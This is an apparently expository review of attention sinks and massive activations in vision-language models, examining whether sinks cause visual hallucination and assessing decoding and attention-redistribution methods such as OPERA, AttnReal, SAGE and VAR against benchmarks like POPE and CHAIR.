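# Attention sinks and visual hallucination in multimodal models: cause or symptom

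## Attention sinks, massive activations and visual hallucination

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a transformer model's attention, regardless of the question or the text the model is producing. Tokens are the units the model processes, such as pieces of words. Sinks usually have little content, and the most common one is the first token of the text. Vision-language models also receive an image as a sequence of tokens, and some tokens for patches of plain background act as sinks too.

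Vision-language models sometimes describe objects, attributes or relations that the image or video does not show, an error called visual hallucination. Vision in general remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy and found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Several studies report stronger sink patterns when a model hallucinates, and many methods try to reduce hallucination by weakening, moving or strengthening sinks. Researchers disagree about whether the sinks cause the errors or only accompany them.

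### How an image reaches the language model

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, describe a typical vision-language model as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The projector maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these image tokens in the same way as word tokens. The sequence usually starts with system instructions, followed by the image, the user's question and the answer as the model writes it. The number of image tokens often depends on the image's size. For the Qwen3-VL models, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, count 256 tokens for an image 512 pixels square and 576 for one 768 pixels square.

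The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector with one number per channel, and the layer adds another vector to it. LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta that underlies the much-studied vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, has 4,096 channels. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

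### Attention and the sum-to-one constraint

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each hidden state by learned matrices to get three vectors. The query $q_i$ represents the kind of content that is relevant at the current position $i$. The key $k_j$ determines how much attention token $j$ attracts from a given query, and the value $v_j$ is what token $j$ passes on. The head then computes

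$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how well token $j$ matches the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The first formula is the softmax function, which makes every weight $\alpha_{ij}$ positive and makes the weights on all visible tokens add up to 1. The output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the values.

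Suppose now that a head links pronouns to the nouns they stand for, and the current token is a comma. No key matches, but the weights still have to add up to 1. If 257 earlier tokens all score −5, each gets about 0.4% of the attention, and the head adds the average of 257 irrelevant value vectors to the comma's hidden state. If the first token scores 1 while the other 256 stay at −5, the first token gets $e^{1}/(e^{1} + 256\,e^{-5})$, or about 61%, of the attention. If that token's value vector is small, the head's output shrinks towards zero and the comma's hidden state barely changes.

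In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the no-op theory (the head performs no operation) and describe the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. The example also shows why a large attention weight does not prove a large influence. A head's output depends on the weight times the value, and a sink can have a large weight but a very small value.

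### Text sinks

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. One way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered far more than their meaning.

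They argue that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them, which makes them the easiest place for the model to learn to put spare attention.

To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained three small models from scratch. The first used ordinary softmax, the second added 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights could sum to less than 1, and the third had an extra learnable token at the start of every training text. With that token kept in memory, the third model's perplexity was 18.01, and keeping further initial tokens did not improve it. The ordinary model scored 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two. The model with the altered softmax still did worse with one initial token (19.90) than with four (18.01). It relied on its first tokens even though its weights did not have to sum to 1, so that constraint is probably only part of the explanation.

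### Massive activations

Most sinks of this kind coincide with extremely large values in the model's hidden states. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of these values are thousands of times larger than is typical. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 values were this extreme. They appeared in two fixed channels, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Other models have them at further punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of".

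These massive activations arise abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Before the softmax, the attention scores are slightly positive for these tokens and negative for most other keys, which is enough to give these tokens most of the weight after the softmax.

Sun and colleagues then intervened by setting the massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B went to infinity, and its mean accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no damage. When the researchers instead set the massive values to their average over 100 texts, accuracy barely changed, at 68.94%. So the model depends on these values, but they work like a constant learned in training, and their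 exact size on a given input carries almost no information.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward network controls the constant. When the value on that channel is high enough (or low enough, depending on the model), the network's output contains massive activations.

### Visual sinks and the two criteria for finding them

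Kang and colleagues noticed that certain image tokens in vision-language models drew heavy attention from every word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same patches drew heavy attention from both "knife" and "cup", although they showed neither object. These visual sinks lay mostly in the background and had unusually large values on the same channels as the first text token, which is also a sink. Kang and colleagues concluded that both kinds of sink come from one mechanism inherited from the language model.

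Unlike the text sink at the first token, a visual sink changes position from image to image. Its position does not depend on the question, because the question comes after the image and cannot affect the image tokens' hidden states. Some image tokens, called encoder sinks, already have extreme values when they leave the vision encoder. Decoder sinks form only inside the language model.

Studies mostly identify visual sinks by their activations, using one of two ratios. Both start from the largest magnitude that a token has on the sink channels, the few channels where the language model's massive activations occur. The concentration ratio $\phi$ of Kang and colleagues divides this by the token's own root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared values. The massive-activation ratio $\Psi$ divides it by the median magnitude across the layer:

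$$\phi = \frac{\max_{d \in S} |x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} x[d]^2}}, \qquad \Psi = \frac{\max_{d \in S} |x[d]|}{\text{median magnitude in the layer}} .$$

Here $x$ is the token's hidden state, $D$ is the number of channels and $S$ is the set of sink channels. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink when $\phi$ is at least 20. The other criterion comes from Sun and colleagues, who gave it as a loose rule. Ngnawé and colleagues apply a version of it to image tokens that requires $\Psi$ to be at least 1,000 and the activation value itself to be at least 100.

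In a hypothetical image token with 4,096 channels, one sink channel holds the value 12 and the other 4,095 hold values of magnitude 0.2, which is also the median for the layer. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(144 + 4{,}095 \times 0.04)/4{,}096}$, about 0.274. The concentration ratio is therefore 12/0.274, or about 43.8, which is more than twice the threshold, so the token counts as a sink by this criterion. The massive-activation ratio is 12/0.2 = 60, far below 1,000, so the same token counts as ordinary by that criterion.

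If the sink channel instead holds 2,400, close to what Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B, the massive-activation ratio rises to 12,000. The concentration ratio rises only from 43.8 to 64.0, because the large value also inflates the root mean square in its denominator. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that this ratio cannot exceed $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 for 4,096 channels. As with this invented token, the two criteria disagree about most of the image tokens in many recent models.

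### How researchers measure visual hallucination

Much of the evidence on sinks consists of changes in a few benchmark scores. The most common benchmark is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions are about objects that are in the image and half are about objects that are not. The absent objects are random, popular (the most frequent objects in the whole image collection) or adversarial (the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image). A model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50%. In 2023 some models came close to doing so. The original LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions in the random setting, for an accuracy of 54%.

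CHAIR, which dates from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), scores captions that the model writes freely. It compares the objects in a caption with the objects that human annotators recorded for the image, and it comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}} .$$

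If ten captions mention 50 objects, and five of those objects are absent from the images but all appear in the same two captions, CHAIR-I is 10% and CHAIR-S is 20%. Lower is better for both. The scores are sensitive to the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7% as the average length rose from 64 to 91.

POPE and CHAIR only check whether an object exists. The *AMBER* benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also covers attributes, such as colour, and relations between objects. It includes both free descriptions and questions, and does not need another language model as a judge. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), which uses AMBER to test a method for editing attention, gives its size as 1,004 samples and reports four scores for descriptions: a version of CHAIR; Cover, the share of annotated objects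 that the description mentions; Hal, the share of descriptions with any hallucination; and Cog, which measures how far the invented objects match those a person might wrongly imagine in the scene. Cover matters for work on sinks because a model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects.

Audio-visual models, which receive sound and video as tokens alongside text, can also hallucinate when one modality interferes with the other. For example, a model may report barking because a dog is visible, or a dog because barking is audible. *AVHBench* (2024) tests for these hallucinations and for the ability to tell whether sound and picture belong together. Most of the models it tested struggled with the interference.

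### What would make a sink a cause

A sink causes hallucination if changing only the sink changes the error rate. If something else produces both the sink and the errors, the sink is a symptom, and changing it alone would not change the error rate.

A third factor, such as weak visual evidence, could cause both attention sinks and hallucination. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects that models hallucinated were among the ten most frequent objects in the image collection behind much of their training data, which suggests that models fall back on what is usual. When the visual evidence for an object is weak, a model might name the usual object, and in the same step its heads might put their attention on a sink because no key in the image matches their queries. Sinks and hallucination would then be correlated without either causing the other. Caption length could also produce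 a correlation, because a longer caption has more chances to mention an absent object and more punctuation, where text sinks often sit. We would therefore expect a correlation whether sinks cause hallucination or something else causes both, and only interventions can separate these explanations.

Changing only the sink is difficult, though. Many methods use attention redistribution, which takes weight from sinks and gives it to other tokens while the model runs. Since the weights add up to 1, the other tokens gain whatever the sinks lose, and a better score could come from that gain. Changing one sink can also affect another. Ngnawé and colleagues stopped image tokens that were about to become visual sinks from attending to the text sink. The attention went instead to image tokens with value vectors 1.9 to 6.5 times as large, whose output overwrote the hidden states of the would-be sinks.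 In every model that normally formed visual sinks with massive activations, the block suppressed them on at least two thirds of the images.

The method used to remove a sink also matters. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruined the model's performance, but replacing them with a constant barely affected it. A rise in errors after a crude removal, such as zeroing, may therefore only mean that the removal broke something else.

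There are three main views on how sinks relate to hallucination. The first is that sinks cause it by drawing attention away from the relevant part of the image to uninformative tokens. Su and colleagues take a similar view, listing hallucination among the problems that sinks make worse. The second is that sinks are harmless by-products of softmax attention that absorb surplus attention weight. The third is that some sinks carry useful information, such as information about the whole scene, so suppressing them can remove evidence the model needs.

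## The case that sinks in the generated text lead to hallucination

The oldest version of the view that sinks cause hallucination concerns sinks in the text the model has just written. The image comes before the description, so each new word is further from it. On this view, new tokens increasingly attend to a few punctuation marks in the description, the image loses influence, and the model adds whatever usually appears with the words already written. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient based Self Reflection* (2026) likewise describes models as depending more on earlier text as their outputs get longer.

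### Summary tokens

An attention map is a grid with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *OPERA* that many hallucinations began soon after a bright column appeared in the map, meaning that nearly all later tokens attended to the same earlier token. That token was often a full stop or a quotation mark.

Huang and colleagues call a sink in the generated text a summary token. Earlier research found that text-only language models gather information from the preceding text in a few "anchor" tokens in the early layers, then use those anchors to predict the next token in the later layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that vision-language models do the same with the image. A single summary token cannot hold all the detail of the image, so some of it is lost each time information passes from one summary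 token to the next. When later tokens rely on these summaries, the model relies more on associations it learned in training and less on the image. After writing "road", for example, the model may mention cars that are not there.

To support this, they split long descriptions of 5,000 images at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR for each piece. Later pieces contained more hallucinations. But later pieces both follow more summary tokens and come further into the caption, so this result cannot separate the effect of summary tokens from the effect of position.

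Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at where hallucinations occur in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, using 500 images and three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. They confirmed that hallucinations cluster late in a caption. When they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area, the hallucinations came earlier. The same happened when they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. They argue that the model runs out of objects it can recognise and starts to guess to give a complete answer.

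The extra sentences in the prompt also contain extra full stops, so that experiment fits the summary-token theory too. But cropping the image adds no text, so something other than a build-up of summary tokens must help determine where hallucinations appear.

### How OPERA penalises summary tokens

Huang and colleagues used their observation to build a decoding method, also called OPERA. It modifies beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once (five here), extends each, and retains the most probable. Greedy decoding, the simpler alternative, takes the most probable next token at each step.

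For each candidate, OPERA looks at a window of recently generated tokens, leaving out the image and the prompt. It takes the largest attention weight across heads for each pair of tokens, renormalises these weights and multiplies them by a factor $\sigma$ of 50. It then multiplies the values in each column together and keeps the largest product:

$$\phi = \max_{c} \prod_{i=c}^{t-1} \sigma\, \omega_{i,c} .$$

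Here $\omega_{i,c}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $c$, and $t-1$ is the latest token. Because the score multiplies the weights, it tends to be higher for tokens that get steady attention. If a token has a weight of 4% in each of five rows, every factor is 2 and the product is 32. If the weight is 1% in each row, every factor is 0.5 and the product is about 0.03. With one weight of 40% and four of 1%, the product is 1.25.

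OPERA multiplies $\phi$ by a penalty weight (1 by default) and subtracts the result from the model's score for the candidate next token. This makes OPERA less likely to keep candidates that rely heavily on one earlier token.

A column becomes visible only after several tokens have attended to it, and by then every candidate may contain the hallucination. OPERA therefore also has a rollback step. If the highest-scoring column has been the same for at least 15 recent tokens, the method returns to that summary token and chooses a different word to follow it. After five rollbacks to the same place, it goes back one token further.

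Huang and colleagues tested the method on four models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 500 images. The table gives CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, for captions of up to 512 and up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Greedy, 512 | Beam search, 512 | OPERA, 512 | Beam search, 64 | OPERA, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
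| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 26.2 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 50.4 | 36.2 | 20.2 | 14.2 |

OPERA did better than beam search every time, and on Shikra the difference was large. On LLaVA-1.5, though, its lead over greedy decoding for long captions was 0.4 points, or two captions out of 500. OPERA also shortened the descriptions slightly. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it removed hallucinated content, but a shorter caption also has fewer chances for error.

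If summary tokens cause hallucination by accumulating, we would expect OPERA to help most in long captions. But OPERA's reduction in hallucination relative to beam search was larger at 64 tokens than at 512 for three of the four models. For LLaVA-1.5, the reduction was 24% at 64 tokens and 9% at 512.

On POPE, where answers are little more than a yes or no, OPERA's average F1 score was 0.2 to 3.0 points higher than beam search's. F1 combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model finds). Huang and colleagues expected small gains because such short answers leave little room for the columns to form.

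OPERA chooses a different wording when the attention pattern looks suspicious, but it leaves the attention weights unchanged. This could reduce errors even if the columns were only a warning sign. OPERA's results therefore show that the columns help predict hallucination, but not that they cause it.

### FarSight and the surplus attention

Later methods do change the attention weights. In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "attention collapse" for cases where tokens such as punctuation marks and background image patches receive far more attention than their information content justifies. They attribute hallucination partly to this collapse, which they blame on the rule that attention weights must add up to 1, and partly to the usual way of encoding positions, which weakens attention to distant tokens, including the image.

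Their method, FarSight, addresses both by changing how the model handles future positions. Normally, a token gives zero weight to everything that comes after it. FarSight gives these future positions artificial scores that fall steadily with distance (−0.8, −1.6, −2.4 and so on at the recommended setting) and includes them in the softmax. It then sets their weights back to zero, so no information from the future gets through. Because the future positions absorb some of the attention, the weights on the real tokens add up to less than 1.

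In the earlier example of a head that finds no match, the first token had about 61% of the attention and 256 other tokens shared 39%. With many future positions available, the first token drops to about 52% and the others to 33%, while the artificial slots take 16% (the figures are rounded). Because both groups shrink by the same factor, FarSight, by Tang and colleagues' formula, weakens the head's whole output without shifting attention from the sink to the image. Their pseudocode also multiplies the real scores by the decay rate, and a rate of 0.8 would flatten the distribution somewhat. Attention to the image can also change indirectly, since weaker output from the heads in one layer alters the queries and keys in the next.

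Fewer future positions remain as the text goes on, so later tokens keep more of their attention than earlier ones. Tang and colleagues use this as a signal of absolute position, which is meant to help with the second problem. Their main results come from using both changes together.

On LLaVA-1.5, FarSight reduced CHAIR-S from 48.0% to 41.6% and CHAIR-I from 13.9% to 13.2%. In the same comparison, OPERA did worse on CHAIR-S (45.2%) but better on CHAIR-I (12.7%). FarSight also lowered CHAIR-S by 3.4 to 5.4 points on InstructBLIP, Video-LLaVA and Chat-UniVi. On one benchmark, it raised the accuracy of two models that answer questions about videos, Video-LLaVA by 1.4 points and VILA by 1.9 points.

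FarSight also raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores, from 87.0 to 90.5 on random objects and from 76.6 to 80.4 on adversarial ones. The model answers POPE questions with yes or no, so it generates almost no text in which a sink could form, and sinks in the generated text cannot explain these gains. The gains could come from sinks in the prompt or the image, from the positional change or from the general weakening of the attention heads. Any of these could also account for part of the improvement in captions.

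### AttnReal and the transfer to image tokens

For models with visual hallucinations, Su and colleagues recommend moving attention from sinks to informative image tokens. AttnReal, from *Attention Reallocation*, does this for sinks in the generated text. In Qwen2-VL, total attention to the generated text rose as the description got longer, while attention to the image fell. The hidden states of text and image tokens also formed separate clusters in the last layer. The proposed explanation is that a prediction built mostly from text states follows common language patterns and depends too little on the image.

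At each attention layer, AttnReal finds the generated tokens whose attention weight is more than $T$ times the sequence average. It multiplies their weights by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and divides the freed attention equally among the image tokens. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the average weight is 0.1%, so with the default $T = 1$, any generated token above 0.1% counts as a sink. If a full stop receives 10% of the attention and $\alpha$ is 0.4, it keeps 4%, and each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens gains about 0.01 percentage points.

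AttnReal reduced hallucination much more than OPERA did. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, CHAIR-S fell from 47.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 5.3%, while F1 for the objects mentioned barely changed (77.1 to 77.3). In the same tests, OPERA reduced CHAIR-S from 51.8% with ordinary beam search to 48.6%. AttnReal also worked on Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the six models tested, where CHAIR-S fell from 30.0% to 21.0% with no change in F1. It adds about 2% to the computation per token, whereas OPERA needs roughly ten times as much computation as greedy decoding.

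As $\alpha$ falls and the method's effect grows stronger, F1 first rises and then declines because the model starts to leave out real objects that it has less confidence in. On AMBER with greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B still mentioned about 51% of the annotated objects, but MiniGPT-4's coverage dropped from 62.6% to 56.7%. Some of MiniGPT-4's improvement may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects.

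AttnReal changes attention itself, so it is better evidence for the causal view than OPERA. But as with any method that redistributes attention, the improvement could come from the attention that the image gains. PAI, an earlier method that strengthens the image's influence without singling out sinks, reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 29.6%. At a milder setting chosen to match PAI, AttnReal scored 30.6%, with a higher F1 (78.3 against 76.0). Giving the image more weight may be enough to produce most of the reduction, though this also reduces the weight on everything else, including sinks.

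Values of $T$ from 0.1 to 100 gave similar trade-offs between CHAIR and F1, although in a sequence of 1,000 tokens they correspond to sink cutoffs between 0.01% and 10% of the attention. This may be because a few strong sinks hold most of the attention on the generated text, so every cutoff frees a similar amount. It could also mean that it doesn't matter which tokens lose attention as long as the image receives more. To test these explanations, researchers could take the same amount of attention from ordinary text tokens and give it to the image, or take it from the sinks and give it to other text. AttnReal's ablations varied only the cutoff, the strength and the random seed.

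### SAGE decoding and the five-step window

Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding (SAGE; Shukla and Kira, 2026) uses sinks as checkpoints. The method is based on the observation that, across two image datasets, 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five decoding steps after a sink token. The name "SAGE decoding" distinguishes it from Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis, a later, unrelated method with the same acronym.

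This link may be weaker than it sounds, because sinks are common in ordinary prose. If every eighth token is a sink, five of the seven tokens between sinks lie within five steps of the previous sink, so errors scattered at random among those seven would fall inside the window 71% of the time. The figure rises to 83% if every seventh token is a sink, and to 100% if every sixth token is. Uneven spacing lowers it. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 12 ordinary tokens, one token in eight is still a sink, but only 7 of every 14 ordinary tokens (50%) are inside the window.

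Shukla and Kira report no base rate, so we can't tell whether 88.4% exceeds chance, or by how much. The best comparison would be the share of correctly described objects that fall within the same five steps. New objects often appear just after a comma or an "and", whether or not they are in the image. The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' finding that hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a summary token. If every fifteenth token were a summary token, 10 of the 14 tokens in between, again 71%, would be that close by chance.

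Another problem is that SAGE decoding identifies sinks from a fixed list of punctuation marks and the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet", without measuring how much attention they receive. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) cautions that the words that act as sinks may differ from model to model, so some items on the list may not be sinks in a given model. The 88.4% figure directly describes only how close errors are to punctuation and conjunctions.

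Whenever the model writes a token from the list, SAGE decoding checks the phrase before it:

1. A language-processing tool picks out the nouns and adjectives written since the last checkpoint.
2. The method maps where the sink token attends in the image, using the middle layers of the language model.
3. For each noun or adjective, it makes a second map with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to find the image regions that most affect a prediction, and it merges these maps into one.
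4. It divides the area that the two maps share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.5, it sharpens the model's attention on the same regions, and otherwise it spreads the attention more widely over the image.

With SAGE decoding, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 21.3% and a CHAIR-I of 5.2%, averaged over caption limits of 256 and 512 tokens. The best of six competing methods scored 25.7% and 7.2%, and OPERA scored 45.2% and 12.4%. SAGE decoding also had the lowest CHAIR-S on Shikra and InstructBLIP, but rival methods were slightly ahead on MiniGPT-4 (23.5% against 23.8%) and Qwen2-VL (20.1% against 21.1%). On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 57.2% of the annotated objects with SAGE decoding, more than with any competing method, so its low error rate there did not come from mentioning fewer objects.

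Two ablations help explain the improvement. In the first, Shukla and Kira kept the checkpoints but removed Grad-CAM, using only the attention map to decide whether to sharpen or spread attention. CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 21.3% to 47.4%, close to what other studies report for the unmodified model. Adjusting attention at sink tokens achieved little without an independent check on the model's use of the image.

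In the second, they kept the full check but ran it every ten tokens instead of at sinks, and CHAIR-S rose to 39.4%. This is the closest they come to a control for chance, and it suggests that the timing of the checks matters. But a check every ten tokens often falls in the middle of a phrase, and may run less often than a check at every comma and conjunction. A fairer control would run the same number of checks, at phrase boundaries where the model's attention does not concentrate.

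Shukla and Kira themselves describe sinks as marking the points where a model moves from one concept to the next, which is a good reason to check the description at those points even if the attention on the comma does no harm. SAGE decoding does not specifically take attention away from sinks, so its success is compatible with sinks being only a symptom.

### Inputs built to induce sinks

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models hallucinated more when given images built to exploit sink behaviour. This suggests causation more strongly than a correlation in ordinary captions does, because the researchers chose the images. The extra errors therefore cannot be due to some images being harder to describe.

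However, it does not isolate the sink. A changed image produces different image tokens, which affect hidden states and attention throughout the model. The same alteration could create a sink and also damage the visual evidence, and that damage might cause the hallucination. In *KVSmooth*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly object that earlier work on reducing sinks did not explain why sinks would trigger hallucinations. To separate the two effects, one could keep the altered image and block only the induced sink, replacing its contribution with a typical value rather than zero. If the extra errors disappeared, the sink was probably responsible for them. If they remained, the cause lay elsewhere in the altered input.

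## The case that background image patches crowd out visual evidence

Visual sinks, unlike sinks in the generated text, exist before the model generates the first word of its answer, so they could also explain wrong answers to POPE's yes/no questions. In this version of the causal view, a few background patches draw attention away from the patches that show the relevant object, so too little information about the object reaches the answer.

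### How Visual Attention Redistribution works

Kang and colleagues used their discovery of visual sinks to build Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), a three-step method that needs no training.

1. **Finding the sinks.** At each layer, VAR uses the concentration ratio to find the sinks, in the text as well as in the image.
2. **Choosing the heads.** VAR skips any head that puts less than 20% of its attention on the image. For the others, it calculates what share of the attention on the image goes to tokens that are not sinks:

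$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_{ij}} .$$

Here $I$ is the set of all image tokens and $V$ is the subset that are not sinks. VAR selects the head if $r_i$ reaches a threshold of 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks, or 0.8 or 0.9 for other tasks. Kang and colleagues call the selected heads image-centric.

3. **Moving the weight.** In these heads, VAR takes 60% of the attention on every sink and divides it among the tokens in $V$, in proportion to the attention they already have:

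$$\alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} + \Omega \, \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in V} \alpha_{ik}}, \qquad \Omega = 0.6 \sum_{s \in B} \alpha_{is} .$$

$B$ is the set of all sinks, in the text and in the image. The last layer stays as it is.

VAR selects image-centric heads separately for each text token. In one example, the token "Sub", from "Subway", had more such heads than "in", which the model could work out from the question alone.

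Suppose a head puts 50% of its attention on the first text token, 10% on visual sinks, 30% on other image tokens and 10% on other text. The image gets 40%, and three quarters of that goes to non-sink tokens, so $r_i$ is 0.75 and VAR selects the head on a hallucination benchmark. VAR then moves 60% of the attention on the first token and the visual sinks, or 36 percentage points, to the other image tokens, which go from 30% to 66%. A patch that had 3% now has 6.6%.

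In this example, 30 of the 36 points come from the first text token and only 6 from visual sinks. VAR also does not change the heads where visual sinks receive most of the attention on the image, because $r_i$ is below 0.5 there. So even if VAR reduces hallucination, visual sinks may not have been the cause.

The choice of heads is essential. When Kang and colleagues moved attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on POPE and two other benchmarks. They also blocked the text tokens' access to the image in some heads only. Blocking access in the image-centric heads hurt POPE scores more than blocking it in random heads, while blocking it in the heads that VAR rejects made little difference. Heads dominated by visual sinks therefore seem to contribute little to the answer, perhaps because the sinks have crowded out the evidence, or because these heads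 do some other job that doesn't require the image.

### VAR's results on hallucination benchmarks

Kang and colleagues tested six models. The table gives CHAIR-S and accuracy on POPE, both in per cent.

| Model | CHAIR-S, unmodified | CHAIR-S, VAR | POPE, unmodified | POPE, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 | 43.2 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 | 17.3 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 42.9 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
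| VILA-13B | 31.0 | 29.7 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 | 30.1 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 | 31.8 | 87.8 | 88.6 |

VAR improved every score, but not by much. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it lowered CHAIR-S by 1.8 points, whereas AttnReal, which takes attention from sinks in the generated text, lowered it by 24 points in the AttnReal paper's own tests. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 51.0% to 45.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For Qwen2-VL-7B it fell from 44.1% to 43.5%, a difference of less than one answer out of 96.

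An ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B compared three ways to reallocate attention taken from the sinks. Giving it to the image raised POPE accuracy from 84.8% to 85.9%, and splitting it between image and text raised accuracy to 85.3%. Giving it only to text lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Accuracy rose only when the image gained attention, so weakening the sinks is not enough to reduce errors.

### The masking test

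Before building VAR, Kang and colleagues tested whether visual sinks affect the model's answers. They blocked text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to any visual sink and ran the model on POPE. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. They also measured how much each image token adds to the hidden states of the text tokens, by multiplying its attention weight by the vector it passes on. Despite their high attention weights, visual sinks added much less than the average image token.

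Visual sinks add almost nothing to the output, yet VAR reduces hallucination by taking attention from them. Kang and colleagues explain this by treating the attention on sinks as a surplus. The model loses nothing when VAR takes it, and other research suggests that these models attend too little to images. On this account, a visual sink does no harm through its content, but the attention weight on it would be more useful elsewhere.

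But the masking test also frees that weight, because it sets the sinks' attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so all the other weights grow. If visual sinks were taking needed attention from the relevant patches, we would expect masking to improve the model's score, at least slightly.

The amounts of attention involved could explain why it did not. In the example head above, masking removes the 10% on visual sinks, and every other weight grows by a ninth. The ordinary image tokens go from 30% to 33.3%, while the first text token goes from 50% to 55.6%. VAR would add 36 points to the same image tokens, about eleven times the 3.3 points they gain from masking. Both results make sense if visual sinks hold fairly little attention and VAR's gains come mostly from the weight on the text sink. VAR would then still be a useful method, but its success would not support the idea that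 background patches crowd out the evidence.

If sinks add almost nothing to a head's output, taking weight from them barely changes that output, and VAR's main effect in the example is to multiply the contribution of the ordinary patches by 2.2. A method that amplified the same heads without changing the sinks' weights should then work about as well.

Kang and colleagues point out two limitations of the masking test. Forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so the result may not reflect the tokens' normal role. They also chose new random tokens at each layer, whereas the sinks stay in much the same places. With eight tokens masked per layer, random selection over 32 layers would mask about 208 of the 576 image tokens at least once. Random masking therefore affects far more of the image, although most of those tokens are masked in only one or two layers.

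Visual sinks also fall in the background only somewhat more often than image tokens in general. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 90.5% of visual sinks on Pascal-VOC images lay outside the annotated objects, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

### Concentrated attention in wrong answers

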